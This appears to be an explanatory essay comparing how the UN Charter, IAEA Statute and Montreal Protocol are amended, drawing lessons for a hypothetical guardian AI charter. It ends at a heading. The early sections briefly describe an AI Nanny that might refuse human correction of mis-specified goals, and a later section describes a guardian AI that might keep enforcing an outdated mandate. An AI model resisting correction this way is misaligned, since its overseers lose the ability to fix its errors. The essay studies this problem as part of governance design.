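# How the UN Charter, the IAEA Statute and the Montreal Protocol are amended, and what a guardian AI charter could borrow

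## Background: amendment rules and the idea of a guardian AI charter

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligent system, far more capable than any human, with a limited mandate to protect the world. It might, for example, stop anyone from creating dangerous AI but leave humans to govern themselves in everything else. Such a system would need a charter, the founding document that sets its mandate and the human authority over it. It would also need a global AI authority, an international body of humans that holds the charter and can change it. Neither the AI nor the authority exists, so the question of how people should amend the charter is still theoretical.

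States have decades of experience with a similar problem. The treaties behind the United Nations (UN), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the protection of the ozone layer all include rules for amending them.

### Origins of the guardian AI idea

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2001), describes an early version of the idea called the "Sysop Scenario", after the system operator of a computer network. In it, a superintelligent AI with goodwill towards humans becomes "one underlying operating system for the Solar System". People can live under almost any rules they like, and the Sysop steps in only when someone tries to harm someone else. For example, a person can do anything with the matter he controls except turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house.

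Yudkowsky had two reasons for preferring one such system to many independent ones. If every new superintelligence founds its own separate community, sooner or later one of them will be an aggressor. And if defences turn out stronger than weapons, nobody can rescue people tortured by their own community's rulers. In his scenario, the AI rather than its programmers would decide whether to adopt or drop the arrangement, based on the results it predicted. The scenario therefore has no procedure for humans to amend the mandate.

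Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) offers a more general term. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would each qualify. The machine would not have to govern in the ordinary sense. Bostrom imagined one, close to a guardian AI, that people would hardly notice from day to day, a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security.

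*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, by the AI researcher Goertzel (2011), gave the fullest specification. Goertzel wanted to delay the Singularity, the point at which superhuman AI transforms the world beyond prediction, until people understood how to bring it about well. His AI Nanny would be more intelligent than humans by roughly as much as humans are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its programmed goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work and helping to abolish disease and scarcity, which makes its mandate wider than a guardian AI's. It would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was arbitrary. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considered a Nanny that would delay the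 Singularity permanently.

Two of the Nanny's other goals are in tension. It would have a strong inhibition against modifying its own goals, but it would also have to stay open-minded when thoughtful humans suggested that it was misinterpreting those goals. Goertzel considered the objection that if people discover they specified the goals wrongly, the Nanny will not let them correct the mistake. He called this a tough problem without a perfect solution. He offered the open-mindedness goal as a partial answer, but conceded that the system might misinterpret that goal too. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted that the Nanny was an easier project. According to GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they argued that making one safe would require solving most of the problems of making a fully "Friendly" AI.

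### Why the mandate needs a rule for change

A mandate that nobody can alter preserves its drafters' mistakes. A charter would define "dangerous AI" by the machines of the decade in which it was written, and the guardian would go on enforcing that definition after it had stopped making sense. Ordinary states have some protection against such errors. Bostrom pointed out that a badly run state may lose ground to competitors, its people may leave, and better-run neighbours offer a model for reform. A singleton has no neighbours, and he thought that one might prove perpetually stable. A mandate that is easy to alter has the opposite weakness, because whoever can rewrite the guardian's instructions controls it. If a bare majority on a governing council could amend the charter, that majority could exempt its own laboratories from a ban on dangerous AI or extend the ban to its rivals' ordinary computers.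 Capturing the amendment procedure would then be the easiest route to world power, because the guardian would enforce either change.

The charter therefore has to allow correction while making capture difficult, but a rule that helps with one tends to hurt the other. Treaty drafters have faced a milder form of this problem.

### Three regimes with amendment rules

States founded the United Nations in 1945. Its aims include international peace and security, human rights, humanitarian aid and sustainable development (Ghana Mission to the UN, *United Nations brief*). The founding treaty, the UN Charter, set up six main organs. All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, the only organ with universal representation (United Nations, *Main Bodies*). The Security Council has 15 members: ten that serve two-year terms and five permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and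 the United States (United Nations, *Membership of Principal UN Organs*). The organisation has no army and levies no taxes (United Nations, *UN Structure*), so it depends on the political will of its members in a way that a guardian AI would not.

The IAEA dates from 1957 and had 181 members in December 2025 (Wikipedia, *Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency*). Under its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, the Agency promotes the peaceful use of atomic energy and applies safeguards so that materials under its supervision are not used for military purposes. Every member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets each year. The Board of Governors, which had 35 members in 2025–2026 (IAEA, 2025), carries out the Agency's functions. The outgoing Board designates some members of the next Board from the member states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General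 Conference elects the rest. A Director General heads the staff for four-year terms, under the Board's control.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 to phase out substances that destroy the ozone layer. It entered into force on 1 January 1989 and has 198 parties. The original text required industrialised countries to freeze and then halve their production and use of the five most common chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2000. Developing countries received ten extra years for each obligation, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. The Protocol has a lighter structure than the other two regimes. Its governing body is the Meeting of the Parties, supported by a secretariat in Nairobi, according to the explainer *What is the Montreal Protocol*. When the parties change the controls, they start from regular assessments by expert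 panels.

### Adoption, entry into force and coverage

*Treaty amendment procedures*, by the political scientists Bélanger and Morin (2023), compares amendment rules across 691 environmental treaties. It divides every procedure into three parts: how the text of an amendment is approved, when the amendment becomes law, and whom it binds.

Adoption is the vote or consensus by which a body approves the text. Some treaties require unanimity and others a qualified majority, such as two-thirds. If the rule requires two-thirds of all members, staying away or abstaining has the same effect as voting no, whereas absent states are not counted if it requires two-thirds of those present and voting. Diplomats often seek consensus instead of voting, but the voting rule still affects the bargaining because everyone can work out who would win a vote.

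An amendment enters into force when it becomes legally binding. Adoption alone is rarely enough. Each government usually also has to give formal consent, called ratification or acceptance, often after a vote in parliament. A treaty may require this consent from every party or only from a set share of them. Some treaties instead use tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect unless one state, or a large enough group of states, objects before a deadline.

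An amendment rule's coverage is the set of states that an amendment binds. Under the mildest rule, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Under a somewhat stricter rule, it binds every state that has not formally objected, so a reluctant government must opt out publicly. A few treaties require each state to accept the amendment or leave. Under the strictest rule, an amendment binds all parties, and a state that opposed it must either withdraw from the whole treaty or comply with an obligation it never accepted.

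Drafters can combine these rules almost freely. Bélanger and Morin found 52 combinations in use, which they grouped into four types. A figure such as "two-thirds" is therefore not very informative by itself. An IAEA amendment, for example, needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting to be adopted, and acceptance by two-thirds of all members to enter into force. The IAEA has 181 members, and its General Conference has a quorum when 91 attend. If only 91 attended and all voted, 61 votes would adopt an amendment, but it would still need 121 acceptances.

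### Control, adaptability and flexibility

In Bélanger and Morin's analysis, states designing a treaty's amendment procedure must trade off control, adaptability and flexibility. Control is the power the procedure gives an individual state over changes to the treaty. Adaptability is how easily states can secure the changes they want. Flexibility is how easily a state can get an exemption from a change, so that different parties have different commitments. A treaty that can be amended for all parties by majority vote is adaptable but not at all flexible in these senses, although the two words overlap in everyday use.

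Unanimity gives each state the most control, but it makes negotiation very hard. Every party can block the result, and agreements that would have benefited nearly everyone fail. The difficulty grows with the size of the group, so states in large treaties have a motive to give up some control and ask for flexibility as insurance against decisions they dislike. Bélanger and Morin clarify this exchange by separating control from consent. A state that loses its veto but keeps a right to opt out can no longer stop the others from changing the treaty, but it still decides which changes bind it.

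Flexibility also has a drawback, because parties to the same treaty end up with different obligations. Parties to the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals, added 20 substances to an original list of 12. When Bélanger and Morin wrote, China had accepted 11 of the additions, India eight and Australia none. A chemicals treaty can still work with such gaps, but even one gap might defeat a ban on dangerous AI, if a single system built outside the ban could cause the disaster that the guardian is meant to prevent.

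### The default rules of treaty law

When a treaty has no amendment clause, the fallback is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force on 27 January 1980 and has 119 parties. Much of it consists of rules that states already followed as custom.

Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets parties amend a treaty by agreement, as a general rule. The Convention's ordinary rules for making treaties apply to that agreement unless the treaty provides otherwise. Bélanger and Morin read those rules as requiring all parties to consent to the amendment's adoption, or a two-thirds majority if the vote takes place at an international conference. Entry into force then requires ratification by all parties, or by whatever share of states the original treaty needed to enter into force.

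Article 40 deals with treaties among many states. Anyone who proposes an amendment must notify all the parties, and each has a right to take part in the decision and the negotiation. An amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it. If states A and B accept an amendment and state C refuses, A and B follow the new text between themselves and the old text in their dealings with C. Unless it says otherwise, a state that joins the treaty later becomes a party to the amended version, and to the old version in relation to C.

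These defaults protect each state's consent at almost every step. If states made a guardian AI charter a treaty without an amendment clause, any founding state could probably block a correction, and a correction that passed could leave the guardian with different instructions for different countries.

### Four procedures side by side

All three regimes replaced the defaults with their own rules. Under Article 108 of the United Nations Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of all members in the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of all members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. Today, two thirds is 129 members. Any permanent member can therefore block an amendment alone, while the other 188 members can do so only in large groups. Once in force, an amendment binds every member.

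No state can veto an amendment under Article XVIII of the IAEA Statute. The great powers had more weight in bringing the Statute itself into force, which required 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. That condition does not apply to amendments. A member unwilling to accept an amendment may withdraw from the Agency.

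The Montreal Protocol can be changed in two ways. Under *Article 2*, the control article published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the parties can adjust the limits on substances the Protocol already covers. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, including most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The adjustment then binds every party without ratification. To control a new substance, the parties must use the slower amendment process in the Protocol's parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (not the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). Under the default rule in UNEP's *Article 9*, the parent treaty's amendment article, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it.

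| Procedure | Adoption | Entry into force | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 108 | Two-thirds of all General Assembly members | Ratification by two-thirds of members, including all five permanent members | All members |
| IAEA Statute, Article XVIII | Two-thirds of members present and voting in the General Conference | Acceptance by two-thirds of all members | All members; an unwilling member may withdraw |
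| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Consensus; failing that, two-thirds of parties present and voting, with majorities of both developing and other countries | No ratification; six months after formal notice, unless the decision provides otherwise | All parties |
| Montreal Protocol amendment | Consensus; failing that, two-thirds of parties present and voting | By default, 90 days after ratification by two-thirds of parties | Accepting parties only |

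## The UN Charter and the permanent members' veto over amendments

Of the four procedures, only the UN Charter's lets a single state block a change that every other member wants. Only the five permanent members have this power, and none of them can lose it without its own consent.

### Article 108 step by step

An amendment begins with a vote in the General Assembly, where it needs the support of 129 of the 193 members. Article 108 gives the permanent members no special power at this stage, so the Assembly could adopt the text even if all five voted no.

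Each government then follows its own constitutional procedure to decide whether to ratify. In the United States, for example, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 vote, 34 can veto the amendment even if the president supports it.

The amendment needs 129 ratifications to enter into force, including those of all five permanent members and at least 124 of the other 188 members. If 65 of those 188 refuse, only 128 ratifications are possible and the amendment fails. One permanent member therefore has the same blocking power as 65 other states. It does not have to vote against the amendment or give a reason. Article 108 sets no deadline, so never ratifying blocks the amendment as effectively as refusing.

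The number of ratifications required rises with the membership. It was 34 when the UN had 51 members and 76 when it had 114, and it is 129 today. New members therefore make the ordinary threshold harder to reach, but they do not weaken the five permanent members' veto.

The permanent members can also block any change to their veto powers. Article 27 lets each of them block the Security Council's decisions on all but procedural matters, and Article 108 lets each of them block amendments. Changing either article requires ratification by all five, as does any change proposed by a review conference under Article 109. An amendment removing one permanent member's seat would therefore need that state's own ratification.

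### Why the founders accepted the veto

Smaller states contested the veto at the San Francisco conference, where governments drafted the Charter between April and June 1945. The great powers arrived with a voting formula that Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin had settled at Yalta in February. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a secret cable from Australia's two leading delegates, describes the debate that opened on 17 May. New Zealand complained that the formula was far from clear and invited the four sponsoring governments to explain exactly which decisions the veto covered. Only Britain replied. Its delegate, Alexander Cadogan, gave his personal opinion that the veto could not stop an inquiry into a dispute.

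Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, also had a proposal on the amendment procedure. According to the American delegation's minutes, published by the US State Department, a subcommittee was about to consider it. During the delegation's meeting, the Secretary of State planned a conversation about "how to handle Mr. Evatt".

The smaller states gave way because the likely alternative was an organisation without the great powers, or no organisation at all. The United States had never joined the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and Japan, Germany and Italy had left it in the 1930s. The new organisation would have no army, so it could enforce peace only with the forces of its strongest members. In the article *Reinventing the United Nations*, which argues for a review of the Charter, Daley (2026) likewise explains the veto as the means of securing the major powers' participation.

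The veto over amendments protected the permanent members' veto in the Security Council, which is set out in Article 27. Without it, two-thirds of the UN's members could have amended that article as soon as the great powers had joined, and the assurance that had brought them in would have been worthless. The smaller states obtained a clause on a future review conference and a recorded understanding about withdrawal, but neither allowed them to change the Charter over a permanent member's objection.

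### Every amendment so far

The Assembly has adopted three sets of Charter amendments, and all of them came into force. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* lists them. Two of the sets enlarged the Economic and Social Council, the UN organ that coordinates economic and social work.

| Articles | Change | Adopted | In force | First and last permanent members to ratify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
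| 23, 27 and 61 | Security Council enlarged from 11 to 15 members and its voting majority raised from seven to nine; Economic and Social Council enlarged from 18 to 27 | 17 December 1963 | 31 August 1965 | Soviet Union (10 February 1965); United States (31 August 1965) |
| 109 | Security Council votes needed to call a review conference raised from seven to nine | 20 December 1965 | 12 June 1968 | Republic of China (8 July 1966); France (18 October 1967) |
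| 61 | Economic and Social Council enlarged from 27 to 54 | 20 December 1971 | 24 September 1973 | People's Republic of China (15 September 1972); United States (24 September 1973) |

The amendment to Article 109 only changed one number to match the new size of the Security Council, but it took the longest to come into force, nearly 30 months. According to United Nations records, all five permanent members had ratified it by October 1967. It still needed more ratifications from other members, and it came into force almost eight months later, on the day Botswana ratified. Even a minor correction can take years if dozens of governments have to approve it through domestic procedures and few of them have a reason to hurry.

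In 1973 a permanent member determined when a Charter amendment took effect. According to the United Nations, the United States ratified the second enlargement of the Economic and Social Council more than three months after the other four permanent members, and the amendment took effect on the day of the US ratification.

None of these amendments reduced the permanent members' veto or changed who held it. They therefore show that the five will accept some changes to the Charter, but not that they would accept a change to their own position.

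### How the 1963 amendments passed

By 1963 decolonisation had more than doubled the UN's membership, but the Security Council still had only 11 seats, six of them elected. African and Asian states went from 13 of the 51 original members to 61 of 114 by 1965, yet they held only two of the elected seats and shared a third with Eastern Europe.

These states wanted a larger Council, and nearly everyone agreed in principle, but the number of seats was hard to settle. An earlier draft would have enlarged the Security Council to 13 members and the Economic and Social Council to 24. On the afternoon of 16 December 1963, the African and Asian states agreed with the Latin American states to raise the figures to 15 and 27. They reserved five of the ten elected Security Council seats for Africa and Asia. A committee approved the new texts that evening, and the full Assembly voted the next day, the last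 of its session.

The Assembly adopted the Security Council amendment by 97 votes to 11, with four abstentions, and the Economic and Social Council amendment by 96 to 11, with five abstentions. Among the permanent members, only the Republic of China supported enlarging the Security Council, and none supported enlarging the Economic and Social Council. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter* records that all five nevertheless ratified both amendments within 21 months.

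| Permanent member | Vote on Security Council | Vote on Economic and Social Council | Ratified | Time after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Against | Against | 10 February 1965 | Almost 14 months |
| United Kingdom | Abstained | Abstained | 4 June 1965 | 17½ months |
| Republic of China | For | Abstained | 2 August 1965 | 19½ months |
| France | Against | Against | 24 August 1965 | 20 months |
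| United States | Abstained | Abstained | 31 August 1965 | 20½ months |

The Soviet Union objected that China was not properly represented. The Republic of China, whose government had retreated to Taiwan in 1949, still held China's seat, while Moscow recognised the People's Republic in Beijing. In the UN General Assembly's *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963), the Soviet delegate, Nikolai Fedorenko, said that his government favoured more seats for Africa and Asia, but argued that the Charter required China's ratification and that only Beijing could give it. He added that Beijing preferred to redistribute the existing seats. Albania's delegate accused him of distorting the Chinese position and read out a report by China's state news agency that made the same accusation. The Soviet Union was using its power over the size of the councils to press its view on the Chinese seat.

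France, Britain and the United States mainly objected to the speed of the decision. According to the UN General Assembly's record of the committee debate, *Special Political Committee, 429th Meeting*, France's delegate favoured a reasonable enlargement but said there had been no time to study it thoroughly. Britain's delegate said he fully sympathised with the aim, but the revised figures went further than the earlier proposal and his government had to consider them. The American delegate said the United States would have voted against the higher figures at the previous meeting because supporters of enlargement were still divided, but decided to abstain after more of them agreed. The Republic of China abstained on the Economic and Social Council proposal because the plan for distributing seats seemed to leave China out.

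Supporters of the amendments treated adoption and ratification as separate steps. Algeria's delegate asked any great power that could not support the texts to abstain, because voting against them would make it harder for its government and parliament to change position later. The United Arab Republic's (Egypt's) delegate pointed out that the problem of China arose only at ratification, for which the resolution allowed nearly two years. When France and the Soviet Union asked for a postponement, Ethiopia's delegate replied that the African states had spent more than six weeks negotiating and wanted the Assembly to register their position.

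The strategy worked. After the text was adopted with 97 votes, each permanent member had to decide separately whether to ratify it. The public record explains some of their changes of position better than others.

Beijing announced that it would not object if the amendments were made before it recovered China's seat. This removed the legal objection that Moscow had raised in 1963, and the Soviet mission later cited the announcement in a letter to the Secretary-General. There is no statement in the UN's treaty record that Moscow ratified for this reason. In the same letter, the Soviet mission refused to recognise the Republic of China's ratification. By the mission's own argument, the amendments therefore lacked one permanent member's ratification, but the United Nations treated them as in force.

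Britain and France had accepted the aim of enlargement in 1963, so they did not have to reverse their positions on the substance. The extra time resolved the main objection each had given.

The US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965), the transcript of a hearing on ratification, records the American reasons. President Johnson told the Senate that the United States had abstained to keep its freedom of action while it studied the proposals. He now considered them realistic and equitable. He said a larger Council would reflect the new membership and end the disputes over too few seats, which had led to pressure on the existing ones. He also assured senators that the amendments did not change the permanent members' seats or veto. He admitted that abuse of the veto could seriously hamper the Council's work, but called the veto a "wise and realistic"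 feature of the Charter.

The permanent members did give up a little influence. Under the old rule, a resolution needed seven of 11 votes, so the five permanent members needed the support of two elected members. A resolution now needs nine of 15 votes, so they need four.

Holding out also became more conspicuous as ratifications accumulated. When Johnson wrote to the Senate in April 1965, 63 of the necessary 76 states had ratified, and the Soviet Union was the only permanent member among them. Going by the ratification dates, the 76th came in early June, when Britain and Japan ratified on the same day. After that, only the ratifications of the Republic of China, France and the United States were still needed. The Assembly had asked members to ratify by 1 September, and the American ratification arrived the day before. Article 108 sets no deadline, but the Assembly's request gave governments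 a shared date to work towards.

The amendments took effect on 31 August 1965 "for all Members", according to the protocol certifying their entry into force (United Nations, 1966). Portugal and South Africa had abstained in the Assembly and do not appear in the list of states that ratified, but they were equally bound. Unlike other treaties, the Charter does not let members opt out of amendments, and only the permanent members can veto them.

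### Attempts to enlarge the Council since the 1990s

The General Assembly set up a working group on the size of the Security Council in 1993. In March 1997 the Assembly's president, Razali Ismail of Malaysia, proposed adding five permanent members without a veto and four elected members, for a total of 24. Opponents prevented a vote on the plan. Part of the dispute was over the majority it needed. Razali had wanted to start with a general resolution and leave the formal amendment for later, so the first step might have passed with fewer votes than Article 108 requires. The Assembly ruled this out in November 1998, when it decided that any resolution on enlarging the Council would need the votes of two-thirds of all members.

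Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the Group of Four, tried again in 2005. Their draft would have added six permanent and four elected seats, for a total of 25. The new permanent members would not have used a veto for at least 15 years, until a review had settled the question. The African Union's draft would have given new permanent members the veto at once. A third group, led by states including Italy and Pakistan, wanted to add only elected seats. The Group of Four needed 128 of the 191 votes at the time and was unlikely to reach that number without the African states, which made up more than a quarter of the membership. None of the three drafts came to a vote.

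Intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform began in 2009 but had not produced an amendment by 2026, so the Council is still the size set by the 1963 amendments. The main disagreements are still about whether to add permanent seats, which states should have them and whether they should carry a veto. In March 2026 Daley acknowledged widespread scepticism about reforming the Charter at all.

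The 1963 amendments avoided the hardest part of this problem by creating elected seats, which rotate, so almost any state could hope to occupy one. They also left the regional distribution of those seats to an Assembly resolution. A new permanent seat goes to a particular state and leaves its regional rivals worse off, perhaps for good. Italy has opposed a permanent seat for Germany, and Pakistan has opposed one for India. The Charter offers no practical way to take a permanent seat back, so these states have good reason to resist before one is granted.

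The amendment proposals that have failed since the 1990s never reached ratification, where the permanent members' veto applies, so the veto alone does not explain their failure. No permanent member has ever defeated an amendment that the Assembly had adopted. The veto may still have affected the outcome, because diplomats have little reason to spend years building a majority for a text that one of the five will refuse to ratify. The record of adopted amendments does not show how many ideas governments dropped for that reason.

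### Stability or a frozen balance of power

The favourable reading is that the veto keeps indispensable powers in the UN. The UN cannot compel a great power to obey an amendment it rejects, and trying to do so might drive it out. The veto prevents that confrontation. All five founding powers still have seats more than 80 years later, although China's and Russia's have passed to new governments. Johnson's message to the Senate also supports this reading, because he cited the veto's survival as a reason to ratify.

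Their continued membership is weaker evidence than it looks. The same five states belong to the IAEA, where none of them can veto an amendment, and they may stay in both organisations because they find membership useful. However, the IAEA's work is much narrower, so its experience does not show that the great powers would have joined the UN in 1945 without such a veto.

On an unfavourable reading, the veto preserves the distribution of power of 1945. The five permanent members were the principal victors of the Second World War, and the list cannot change without the consent of all five, however much population, wealth or military strength shifts. Daley argues that the Council's veto has often paralysed collective action, and that the veto over amendments then prevents the reforms that might end the paralysis. Daley also notes that the Charter does not explicitly mention climate change or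 environmental protection. That omission is weaker evidence of the veto's effects, because states have negotiated climate treaties under the UN without amending the Charter.

The Council's size relative to the UN's membership measures more clearly how far the institution has fallen behind. In 1945 the Council had seats for about 22 per cent of members. By 1965 growth in membership had reduced the share to just under 10 per cent, which governments considered low enough to justify an amendment. The resulting enlargement raised it to 13 per cent. It has since fallen to just under 8 per cent, lower than before the enlargement. The Charter has adapted less to the growth since 1965 than to the earlier growth, although its amendment rule is the same.

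Both readings can be right about different amendments. The veto did little harm when a change left the five powers' privileges alone, as in 1963. It is much more likely to block a change to those privileges, which are what needs correcting when the distribution of power is outdated. A guardian AI charter that gave the same veto to the leading AI powers of its founding decade would have the same weakness, because any one of them could keep its position long after the reason for granting it had gone.

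States can escape the Article 108 veto by founding a new organisation. Daley cites two precedents. The American Articles of Confederation required unanimity for amendments, but in 1787 the delegates sent to revise them wrote a new constitution that took effect when nine of the 13 states approved it. In 1945 governments replaced the League of Nations with the UN without using the League's amendment procedure. Both replacements worked because the old institution could not stop its members from leaving. A guardian AI might go on enforcing its original mandate after most states had abandoned the charter, unless its designers had specified when it should recognise a successor.

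## Scheduled reviews and the UN conference that was never held

The smaller states at San Francisco obtained Article 109 of the UN Charter in return for accepting the veto. It lets the members call a conference to review the whole Charter, and it guaranteed them a vote in 1955 on whether to hold one. They voted in favour that year, but the conference has still not met.

### How Article 109 works

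Under paragraph 1, two-thirds of all members of the General Assembly, today 129 of 193, and any nine of the 15 members of the Security Council must vote to call a conference and fix its date and place. The permanent members have no veto at this stage, so nine of the ten elected members could approve a conference even if all five permanent members voted against it. Opponents need 65 states in the Assembly or seven in the Council to block it.

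Each member has one vote at the conference, which can recommend a change to the Charter by a two-thirds majority. The change then needs the same ratifications as an ordinary amendment, including those of all five permanent members. *Reviewing the UN Charter* (Ryan, 2026) treats this as the strongest objection to a conference, since any of the five could negotiate for years and then decline to ratify the result.

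A conference is therefore harder to start than an ordinary amendment, because an ordinary amendment needs no vote in the Council, and it is no easier to finish. Its advantage is that states could examine the Charter as a whole and trade one change for another. Ryan replies to the sceptics that the series of ordinary amendments they prefer would face the same veto each time.

Under paragraph 3, if no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the proposal to call one went onto that session's agenda automatically. A simple majority of the Assembly's members and any seven members of the Council could then call the conference. Paragraph 1 also required seven Council votes at the time, so paragraph 3 lowered only the Assembly's threshold, from 40 of the 60 members to 31.

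Paragraph 3 guaranteed a vote on whether to hold a conference and left the result to the members. Campaigners often describe it as a broken promise to hold one within ten years, as the political scientist Justin Haner does in FPIF's *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter* (2026). Haner also quotes the American delegate John Foster Dulles, who spoke only of "an opportunity to review it in the light of experience", a description that fits the text better.

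### The 1955 decision and the preparatory committee

In November 1953 the Assembly ordered a study of how UN bodies had applied each article of the Charter, mainly to inform the vote due two years later. The United Nations still publishes this work, the *Repertory of Practice*.

The Assembly voted on 21 November 1955 to hold a review conference "at an appropriate time". The Security Council agreed on 16 December, although the Soviet Union voted against and France abstained. Sharei's August 2026 article *Reviving Article 109* cites this vote as proof that the veto does not apply to calling a conference. It is good evidence, since the resolution passed despite a permanent member's vote against it.

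The Assembly did not set a date. It asked for "auspicious international circumstances" and appointed a committee of all UN members to propose a time, place and procedure. Bellion-Jourdan (2026), in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, reads the phrase "at an appropriate time" as a diplomatic way of saying that states had not agreed to go ahead.

In 1957 the committee recommended only that it should continue to exist. In its next debate, in September 1959, 14 states spoke, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1959). Ghana, Ceylon and the Philippines wanted to fix a date for the conference. Most speakers thought a review would be useful because the world had changed since 1945, but considered the time unfavourable.

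The Soviet Union, Romania and Poland opposed any conference and wanted to close the committee. They argued that the Charter was adequate, that states with very different political systems had struggled to agree on it, and that a superficial review might undermine the UN's foundations. They also refused to discuss a review without the People's Republic of China, which did not yet hold China's seat. The committee voted 71 to none, with nine abstentions, to continue its work and report again within two years.

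The Assembly renewed the committee's mandate in 1961, 1962, 1963 and 1965. At its last meeting, in September 1967, the committee again recommended that it continue, but this time it proposed no deadline for another report. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967) states that any member could ask the Secretary-General to reconvene the committee, and that the Secretary-General would consult the other members before deciding. The Soviet delegate repeated that nothing justified a review. The Assembly accepted the committee's recommendation that December.

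### Why the conference did not happen

Soviet opposition cannot explain the delay by itself, because the Soviet Union had no legal power to prevent a conference. The states that favoured a review in principle chose to wait. Moscow could later have vetoed whatever the conference proposed by refusing to ratify it, and this discouraged those states from calling one.

The dispute over China's seat was another obstacle until 1971, when the Assembly recognised the People's Republic as China's representative. No government managed to revive the committee afterwards.

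States also made the most urgent change without a conference. During the 1959 debate, Afghanistan's delegate said that no drastic review was necessary and suggested using Article 108 to change the size and composition of individual bodies. The Assembly did this in 1963, enlarging the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council. This eased the main grievance of the new African and Asian members and weakened the argument for a conference.

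Bellion-Jourdan, who advises states on negotiation, gives more weight to the process. He thinks states concentrated too much on the veto and the Cold War, and that better preparation could have helped. This may be true of the governments that hesitated, but it is less convincing for the Soviet Union and its allies, who told the committee in 1959 that they objected to any review.

Finally, postponing the conference did no immediate harm. The Charter remained in force without it, and governments could extend the committee instead of holding the conference or formally abandoning it.

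The subject returned to the agenda in 1969 at Colombia's request, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. In the 1970s the Assembly created a Special Committee on the Charter, which became a standing forum for discussing the UN's rules. The Assembly has adopted only one Charter amendment since 1969.

### Is paragraph 3 still in force?

Sharei argues that paragraph 3 is "dormant but valid". The Assembly and the Council decided in 1955 to hold a conference, and no later vote has withdrawn that decision. In 1967 the Assembly even chose to keep the committee in existence. Sharei concludes that states have a legal route to a conference but lack the political will to hold one.

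Governments discussed the status of paragraph 3 in 1965, when they amended Article 109 to match the enlarged Security Council. The Secretary-General first proposed deleting the paragraph as obsolete, because the Assembly had already done what it required. His representative later withdrew the proposal for historical reasons. According to the published UN report, the delegates who spoke about the paragraph in the Assembly's legal committee agreed that the Assembly had acted on it in 1955 and that it was in this sense no longer operative. Some added that members should call any future conference only under paragraph 1. One delegate saw a practical reason to keep paragraph 3, since members had not yet fully carried out the 1955 decision and deleting the paragraph might raise doubts about whether that decision still stood.

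The United Nations gives the same explanation in its official note on the amendments. Paragraph 3 still refers to seven Council votes, although paragraph 1 now requires nine, because the Assembly and the Council had already acted on paragraph 3.

The dispute combines two legal questions. One is whether states can use paragraph 3's voting rule again, which would let them call a conference with only 97 votes in the Assembly and seven in the Council. That reading is hard to defend, because the rule applies to a proposal on the agenda of "that session", meaning the tenth.

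Sharei's argument that the 1955 decision is still valid is stronger, since the delegates of 1965 did not cancel it and the Assembly kept the committee two years later. But even a valid decision might not save its supporters much work, because they would still have to fix a date and place, which under paragraph 1 requires a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and nine votes in the Council.

Some supporters want the International Court of Justice to give an advisory opinion on reviving the committee. Bellion-Jourdan warns that this would cause delay and turn a political choice into a legal one, and that the court might rule against them. He suggests that the next Secretary-General could reconvene the committee if members broadly agree. Otherwise, the Assembly could start over with a new resolution.

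### The present campaign

The Article 109 Coalition, an international network of civil society organisations, grew out of a meeting in Nairobi in 2024 and formally launched in 2025. The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* proposes an Assembly resolution in 2027, two years of preparation from 2028, and a conference beginning in 2030.

In an interview for CIVICUS Lens' *Global governance* (2026), the coalition's director, Heba Aly, described how a conference could be called under paragraph 1, by a vote of two-thirds of the Assembly and nine Council members. She considers this well within reach because no permanent member can veto the conference. The campaign can therefore proceed without settling the argument over paragraph 3.

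Several governments have backed the idea. The leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa jointly called for a review conference in November 2024. According to FPIF, Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed the use of Article 109 in September 2025, and Romania called for it in the Assembly in 2026. Kyrgyzstan's president told his diplomats to start considering possible amendments. In September 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the Assembly that the Charter should be reviewed. The Article 109 Coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026) reports that the Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of state and government, also called in June for a conference.

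This is more support than the idea has had for decades, but it is far from 129 votes. Only six of these governments have explicitly called for a conference or endorsed Article 109. Haner also cites 148 countries that asked for UN reform in September 2025, but this is weak evidence of support for a conference, because a government can want a larger Security Council or a cheaper UN without wanting to renegotiate the Charter.

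### A conference without amendments

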